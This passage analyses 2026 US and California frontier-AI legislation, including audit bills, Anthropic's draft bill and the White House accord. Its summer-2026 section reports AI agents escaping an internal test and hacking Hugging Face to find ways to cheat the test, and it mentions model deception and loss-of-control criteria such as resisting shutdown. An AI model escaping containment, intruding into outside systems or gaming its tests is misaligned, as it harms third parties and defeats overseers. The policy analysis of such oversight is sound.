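SB 813 changed considerably in the legislature. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source and describes a new state commission on AI safety, which the final law leaves out. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says the first version would have given developers a legal presumption that might protect them in lawsuits over certified models.

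The signed law dropped that presumption. Under it, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. Suppose criminals use Harrow's model to injure people, who then sue. With a presumption in Harrow's favour, the victims would have had to overcome its certificate. Under the signed law, the certificate is one piece of evidence among others. Mondaq finds the law's wording unclear but thinks it suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The same wording applies to a critical audit, which the victims' lawyers could use against Harrow.

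### Support for audits and opposition to the bill

Audits have unusually wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already accepted third-party auditing. OpenAI endorsed the two California laws and the Illinois bill, and both its June blueprint and Anthropic's framework include outside evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The FRONTIER Act would require less than AVERI wants, because a company that had trained a frontier model for less than $1 billion would have to publish reports on its models but would not need an auditor.

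Labour and consumer groups attacked the June draft, but mainly over its preemption of state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Their opposition is weak evidence of their views on audits, because many of the state laws they were defending do not concern frontier models.

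The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, took nearly the opposite position, supporting the June draft, which made audits compulsory, but opposing California's laws, which made them optional. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it opposed the laws on the grounds that a separate California regime could fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. This suggests that the association cared more about having one set of rules than about avoiding audits.

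Developers may also find audits easy to support because they still decide whether to release a model. People who expect an irreversible accident see this as a limitation. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, called the FRONTIER Act only a "positive step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

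### Would developers choose lenient auditors?

A company that picks and pays its own assessor has a reason to pick a lenient one. The small number of clients makes this problem worse. If there were five very large developers and an assessor worked for two of them, offending one could cost it half its income from this work.

Accountancy is a natural comparison because California's law, AB 1405, treats licensed accountants as already meeting some of its independence requirements. Accountancy had this problem too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids an auditor and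 a developer to hold a financial interest in each other, but it is unclear whether that rules out a lucrative consulting contract.

The bill has some good defences. An assessor that approves an unsafe model can lose its licence, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check the first one's findings. But these threats depend on officials discovering the mistake, which they may not do before an accident.

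The bill would also give auditors, but not developers, broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the rules could not be held liable. The sponsors have a plausible reason for this immunity, since a single disaster above the bill's $1 billion threshold could bankrupt any likely auditor, and few insurers would want the risk. But it removes one of the pressures that keep accountants careful.

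In June, Anthropic suggested assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. This would address the problem more directly, because an assessor could not win business by being lenient. Congress could also let developers pay into a common fund that the government would use to pay the assessors. The July bill includes neither remedy, but adding one would take a fairly small amendment.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

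The duty to hire a licensed assessor begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. This protects developers from a requirement they cannot meet, but it could leave the central part of the act unused for a long time.

The process would be slow even if it started smoothly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first organisation got its licence at the end of September, developers would have until September 2028 to hire a licensed organisation, and the first report could arrive as late as March 2029. Leading developers now release several models a year, so many generations of models would be released without being assessed.

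Independence rules further shrink the pool of qualified auditors. Many people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a frontier developer, so an Under Secretary who read "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly could exclude much of the available talent. California's one-year ban on people auditing work they were responsible for looks like a better rule, because it targets the conflict of interest and lets former employees examine other companies.

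The July bill would ease the shortage by requiring licensed assessors only for the largest companies and letting the assessors subcontract specialised work. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the number of auditors, their capacity and their independence. California's register might help too, by giving auditors a reason to build up their businesses before a federal requirement begins. But with fewer developers required to hire them, assessors would depend more heavily on each one. AVERI's proposal to audit every frontier developer would reduce that dependence but would mean a longer wait for enough auditors.

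### What would auditors measure safety against?

An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed published rules. The yearly AI auditor can similarly compare a developer's practices with the developer's own framework, but a vague framework would be hard to audit against, and a developer could easily satisfy a weak one.

The licensed assessor has the much harder task of deciding whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would produce $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected damage would be $10 billion, so the risk would be acceptable under this definition. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in benefits would fail.

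This is a strange definition of safety because it permits more danger from a more valuable product and doesn't account for whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. The inputs are also guesses. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of catastrophe in this example is 1% or 0.01%, but the expected damage is $10 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would prefer to hire the one with the lower estimate.

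The sponsors' remedy is to let the standard develop. Each applicant proposes its own tests, and expert panels advise on licences. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments and must withdraw an organisation's licence when its methods become obsolete. This is a sensible way to treat an immature science. It would probably work best for cyberattacks and worst for recursive self-improvement, which Trahan's rewrite would add to the auditors' work although there is no accepted way to measure it yet.

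Congress could reduce disagreement by telling assessors to judge specific precautions, such as those that keep outsiders from removing a model's safeguards or stealing its weights, and to state how uncertain they are about the rest. An assessor could then fail Harrow for an untested safeguard without first estimating the value of everything its customers might do with the model.

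## Positions after the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) reports that the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which injured nobody. Models from Anthropic and Meta also entered or tried to enter outside systems during tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By the end of September, companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding”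 AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, which cited Axios.

SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### OpenAI asks for more duties

A month after its disclosure, on 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", a phrase quoted by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted California to add these duties:

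- Developers would monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information.
- They would maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development, including against a model's own attempts to get around internal controls.
- They would promptly notify an organisation in writing if a model in development or testing got past its security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential data.

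The duty to notify would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. But it would not cover failed attempts, and the notice would go to the victim, not to the state or the public.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI calls the new position a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom did not name the bill. That description seems too mild, since in 2025 OpenAI wanted a way to satisfy California without following the state's own requirements, and a year later it wanted to add to them.

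On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. OpenAI had already requested compulsory federal testing in June. Lehane added requests that developers be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards worked, and that governments set common standards for when development should slow or stop.

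He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent verification organizations and auditors. SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use, and AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI still preferred the federal government to organise technical assessments, but would support California's system under SB 813 until Congress acted.

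OpenAI supported all four bills only after the legislature had passed them, so its support could not affect their wording and the company gave up little by offering it. How it acts on unfinished bills is better evidence of what it will accept. In Massachusetts, OpenAI executives wrote to legislators objecting to the AI language in a bill that Anthropic supported, and suggested something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Lehane's post endorses only the "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation.

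OpenAI did not change its position on who decides whether to release a model. Lehane referred Congress to the June blueprint, under which CAISI could recommend improvements but not block a model. His post describes an alignment test before deployment as an internal step the company introduced for its Astra model, although The Next Web lists a compulsory test among OpenAI's requests. Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, but OpenAI would judge for itself when this applied, as with its earlier voluntary commitments.

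### Would the new rules protect OpenAI?

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the California proposals could become a regulatory "moat". Newer developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used meaningful amounts of computing power. Kimura's company might gain from a monitoring law, which makes his criticism more credible. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

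The Next Web made the same complaint about the national rules, arguing that a well-resourced lab already does everything on the list. It also noted that OpenAI was selective about states, having said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations there. Leading the Future, the political network partly funded by OpenAI's president, had meanwhile pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor.

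Lehane answered that the federal rules should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, not to start-ups or open models that compete mainly on cost. He added that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely write their own.

The first part repeats Altman's 2023 answer and has the same gap, because it does not help a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The second part is persuasive for standards that a public body writes. It is less persuasive for the voluntary industry standards that Lehane, in the same post, offers to develop with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support", because the established companies would write those themselves.

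### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

In July, an employee letter called *Pacing the Frontier* put slower development on the industry's agenda. Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, but he did not ask them to stop training. He said they should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so.

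His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face breach. He accepted that the breach did minimal damage, but argued that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

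Amodei offers no calculation for that forecast, which depends on agents becoming more capable without becoming better behaved. It is easier to defend his more general point that a harmless failure is useful evidence about a later system if the developers have not corrected the cause of the failure.

He also said he had not supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show faults such as deception, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

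His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
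3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, paying attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other developers. Sam Altman wrote on X that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, Nautilus reported. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", but his post made no commitment.

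Embedded evaluators are better suited than periodic auditors to detecting incidents like those of the summer. An auditor who visits twice a year, or who examines a model shortly before its release, may learn of an escape months later. Someone present during training and testing might see the warning signs. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. But those officials represent a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas evaluators admitted under a voluntary pledge can stay only as long as the company lets them.

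Anthropic's promise was also narrower than the essay's title suggests. The company agreed to be monitored but did not commit to slowing development of its models unless its rivals did too. This is consistent with its decision in February to drop the pledge to pause alone, and Amodei says that the second step requires coordination. Until there is such coordination, evaluators could confirm that Anthropic was keeping its commitments even if the company had not slowed down.

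Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that a company can delay a product without an agreement, but it is weaker evidence of whether Meta would wait if it might lose the lead by doing so, which is the situation that worries Amodei. Meta became less active in politics that autumn, withdrawing $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections.

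### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

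The main part of the accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. The wording is in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Clause | What each company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure they do not hack systems in unintended ways | What makes a control "robust" |
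| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Who chooses the outsider, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if they do not |
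| Common standards | Meet the other companies regularly to agree on best practices | When they must agree, and on what |
| Future law | Nothing; the accord notes that "it may make sense to codify these steps" | Whether and when Congress should act |

The first clause clearly responds to the summer's incidents and covers models in training, which many earlier promises did not. The third gives outsiders a role, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are adequate. The accord omits embedded evaluators and a slower pace, which Amodei and Altman had endorsed two weeks earlier.

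The accord is unenforceable because it is neither a statute nor an executive order, and it sets no penalty. Its language would also make a breach hard to prove. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, notes that the companies "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official would expect "will" in an enforceable agreement, but the companies use it only for their regular meetings. A later sentence says the companies "are committed to doing this", but it gives no date or standard for an outsider to check against.

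The official also found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments, which it otherwise resembles. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Zuckerberg, who could sign the accord without giving up his objection to a joint slowdown, called it a significant positive step.

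### Trump's case against regulation

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said before the signing that "self-regulation is very important", and afterwards that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026). He has promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and has dismissed calls to slow it down as "negative forces".

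He argues that rules would endanger very large benefits and America's lead, and that they are unnecessary because companies have their own reasons to be careful. Huang made the second argument better at the signing, when he said that "safety is how trust is earned". A business customer will hesitate to use agents that might attack its suppliers.

But every developer already had this incentive before the summer. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Trump's first argument is more serious, because a badly designed law could delay valuable products. But the delay depends on the rule, and the lightest rules under discussion, such as a duty to tell the victim of an intrusion, would cause very little.

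In June, without any new law, Trump's government forced Anthropic to suspend two models. In practice the president has opposed standing rules while keeping the ability to intervene case by case. He also told reporters he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not say what powers it would have.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and admit independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the provisions on halting a model, which caused most of the argument:

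- **Threshold.** The model must threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- **Imminence.** The danger must be both foreseeable and imminent. An evaluator that finds such a danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
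- **One court.** The department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to do so.
- **No other agency.** No other federal department, agency or officer could independently halt a model's development, release or internal use.
- **Preemption.** The law would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of critical incidents.

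A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. However, the bill differs from the framework on several points.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | A missing report, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic danger |
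| Who may block | The agency or a court, as Congress prefers | A court only |
| Emergencies | The agency could act at once, subject to later approval by a court | The agency must go to court first |
| Internal use | Blocking options concern release and deployment | A court could also halt internal use |
| Escape from a test | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable if the model gains access to outside systems |
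| Preemption | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Included, with weaker powers to block |

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, finds that agents running on an unreleased model have twice escaped from tests and caused $3 million in damage to other companies. An embedded evaluator thinks the next version, due in nine months, could cause billions. Under the October draft, Harrow would have to report the escapes, which is an improvement on the June framework and on SB 53. But the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a danger nine months away is foreseeable but not imminent in the ordinary sense.

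Amodei warned in September that agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months, which is the same timescale. If he is right, a court applying his company's bill might have to wait for most of that time.

The single court and the bar on other agencies make more sense after the Pentagon's and the Commerce Department's actions against Anthropic earlier that year. A judge would have to hear evidence, and having one court hear all such cases would make decisions more consistent. These provisions would protect any developer from a hostile official, but they would also protect careless developers.

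### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers by proposing one. He liked its requirement that evaluators work on a continuing basis and its rules on their access to information, though he thought the access rules might violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. But he found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. It gave officials almost no authority to write further rules and a much narrower emergency power. He accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still want those limits if they did not trust the president to use the powers responsibly.

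The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was much harsher. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accused Anthropic of putting its business interests and its fear of the government ahead of safety. He had not yet read the whole bill and relied partly on Bullock and other early readers, so his first post is better evidence of how Anthropic's allies reacted than of what the bill does. He also objected that Anthropic was offering preemption to an outgoing Congress when a later one might pass a stronger law without it. Democrats won both chambers the following month, which strengthens that objection.

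Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. He then addressed four criticisms, and Mowshowitz answered each.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill would preempt more than disclosure laws such as SB 53. He read it as also barring states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their residents. This mattered because eight states were suing OpenAI and asking a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said that by Anthropic's own June standard the bill was too weak to justify any preemption.

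Cimino said that preemption should be "scalpel-like", that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and liability, and that Anthropic would revise it. The revision would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. This answers part of the complaint, but requiring Harrow to be able to shut down its model is different from letting a state court order it to do so. Mowshowitz still thought the concession was unacceptable because the federal standard was not strong. Bores's point also seems right, since the October draft gives officials fewer grounds to act than the framework did.

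According to Calvin, to get a court order blocking a model, the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give the department's opinion no special weight. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought these requirements might make an order harder to get than under existing law.

Cimino answered that the power to halt a model was substantial and could be abused. He compared the procedure to urgent court orders in workplace safety, and agreed that the threshold must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He added that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the bill would not have prevented the June order. But his assurance is wrong if the prohibition on every other agency is as broad as reported.

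Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. His argument is stronger for a short suspension than for a long one. The 18-day loss of its models hurt Anthropic, but the company recovered. A temporary order with a prompt hearing would limit abuse without making officials prove their whole case beforehand, and Anthropic had listed almost exactly that as an option in June.

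Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold figures from California law, that they did not limit a company's liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. SB 53, however, uses the figures to define which risks a company must assess and disclose, while in Anthropic's draft a high threshold limits the power to stop a model.

The draft would require a developer to report an escape like the one at Hugging Face, so Mowshowitz overstated the problem when he argued that such an incident would trigger nothing under these thresholds. The test for blocking a model is the harm it threatens to cause, so Baker Botts's observation that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths does not settle whether a model could be blocked. Because the harm must be imminent as well as above a high threshold, the test is more restrictive than the dollar figure alone.

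Bores asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face breach and still consider a June proposal sufficient. Cimino pointed to the new provisions on internal use and escapes, and Mowshowitz agreed that the power to halt internal use was a big improvement. Anthropic was also working on stricter incident reports and on ways for government to adjust the pace of the whole industry, a subject Amodei returned to in a November essay.

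The draft would let developers pay evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the government but would not need a licence. Bullock called licensing "the bare minimum", arguing that evaluators would otherwise compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome review. Cimino said only that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", although in June the company had suggested assigning evaluators at random.

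## Licences, bans and speed limits since September 2026

Under most of the federal bills of 2026, a developer could release a model unless an official or a judge stopped it. From September, more legislators and campaigners wanted to require developers to get permission first or to ban them from building certain systems. Two proposals from 2025 had already moved toward this approach.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 licensing framework had not become law, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Congress did not pass the bill, which would have barred anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy and gave it the information it requested. Violators would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department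 would also have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options going as far as nationalisation. The bill fell slightly short of requiring a licence, because developers would have had to submit to the tests but not pass them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement set no minimum period for the ban and did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months.

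### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal released her charter framework on 1 October 2026. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller ones. The authority would also manage federal testing and pay for itself from charter fees. Developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast lists many other conditions, including these:

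- Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and compliant.
- Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
- The board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not take part in search or social media.

Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains Gemini and owns the leading search engine, so it would apparently have to break itself up to qualify. This partly answers the 2023 objection that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. But a legislator who wants only a safety licence would also have to accept a large programme of labour and competition law.

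The framework does not define "AI company", and its $1 billion threshold is a poor measure of danger. A company that transcribes doctors' notes could be worth more than $1 billion and so need a vote of Congress, while a small laboratory with a dangerous model would apply to the authority.

Jayapal modelled her plan on the supervision of national banks, but those banks get their charters from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Congress itself chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States. It declined to renew the first charter in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second in 1832. If OpenAI's charter required an act of Congress, renewal would depend on that year's party politics as much as on the company's safety record. Letting the authority decide every application would avoid this.

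An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, proposed barring frontier developers from going public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, insurance scaled to plausible harms, and a public power to pause training that no contract could override. Companies that are already publicly traded, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would also need the licence for their frontier work.

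The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. The law grants that privilege on the assumption that insurance or regulation deals with a company's harm to others, but nobody can insure against an existential catastrophe. The article adds that Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. That would leave more than $400 billion in bills during any pause. Anthropic sold its shares in November without waiting for Congress.

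### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the federal government had an agency and rules to protect the public.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by a system's capabilities, including the ability to accelerate AI research, access secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

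Those criteria are easier to test than "smarter than people", but the scope of the permanent ban depends on whether a system must meet one of them or all of them. If one is enough, the ban would cover models that companies already have, because models already help their developers do AI research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face entered a secured system without authorisation. If a system must meet them all, a developer could stay within the law by making sure its model obeyed shutdown orders, however capable it became.

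Crowell & Moring also describes the permanent ban as a bar on release. On that reading, a company could still build such a system and use it internally once the temporary pause ended. That would be a serious gap, because the summer's breaches happened during internal tests. But Casar calls the bill a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", which suggests he means it to cover more than release.

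### Why some groups want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has studied how to control advanced AI since long before ChatGPT. It argues that nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than people reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. Engineers learn from failures with most technologies, but MIRI thinks this might be impossible after the first serious failure of a superintelligence, since the system could prevent anyone from correcting it. It wants an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop the largest training runs and require monitoring of AI chips.

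Its researchers acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their enforcement powers, but they consider these outcomes better than a race.

Other groups propose different restrictions. ControlAI, a London campaign group, concentrates on prohibiting superintelligence and the abilities that would lead to it. PauseAI, which organised the 2025 letter about Google's Seoul commitments, wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Irreplaceable, a new American group, began a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write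 good laws.

A halt needs a rule that inspectors can apply. For example, Keep the Future Human, an earlier proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, sets two caps. No developer could use more than 10^27 FLOP (ten times California's threshold) to train a model, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The American government would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, then bring large runs under oversight and licensing within about a year.

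The second cap also restricts computation after training. A training threshold misses this, as o1 showed. Neither cap accounts for improvements in algorithms, so officials would have to keep lowering both.

People who want a halt and people who want licensing disagree mainly about whether tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A licensing agency would have to make that distinction, and MIRI doubts that anyone can do so for systems smarter than their testers. The usual objection to a halt is that it gives up benefits such as new medicines to guard against a danger that may never materialise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' position to Russian roulette, because they themselves tell the government that success might well end human life. His comparison is persuasive if the companies' estimates of that risk are roughly right, but those estimates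 are guesses.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. But he went further than in his September essay on pacing and outlined a law with five elements.

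1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. They would also test how well a developer protects its weights and algorithms from theft.
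3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models' capabilities further.

The second element includes the outline's strongest power. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release if they found a risk unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a defined administrative process. Anthropic's October draft bill would have let only a federal judge act, and only against an imminent catastrophe.

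Amodei also changed his proposal on state law. He now wants a federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. Under his proposal, complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

### How the waiting period would work

The fourth element concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks no current system can build its successor without people, but that one may soon be able to. He calls recursive self-improvement of this kind "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

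People and older models would continue the research during the wait. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, trains a model that would make its research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous model. During a 90-day wait, Harrow does work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so the wait delays the next generation by 30 days. A 14-day wait would delay it by about five days.

If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same 90-day wait would set Harrow back 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives modest help, but slows research more as AI helps more, as a control rod should. It also limits a chain of models, each building the next, to about four links a year with 90-day waits, or 26 with 14-day waits.

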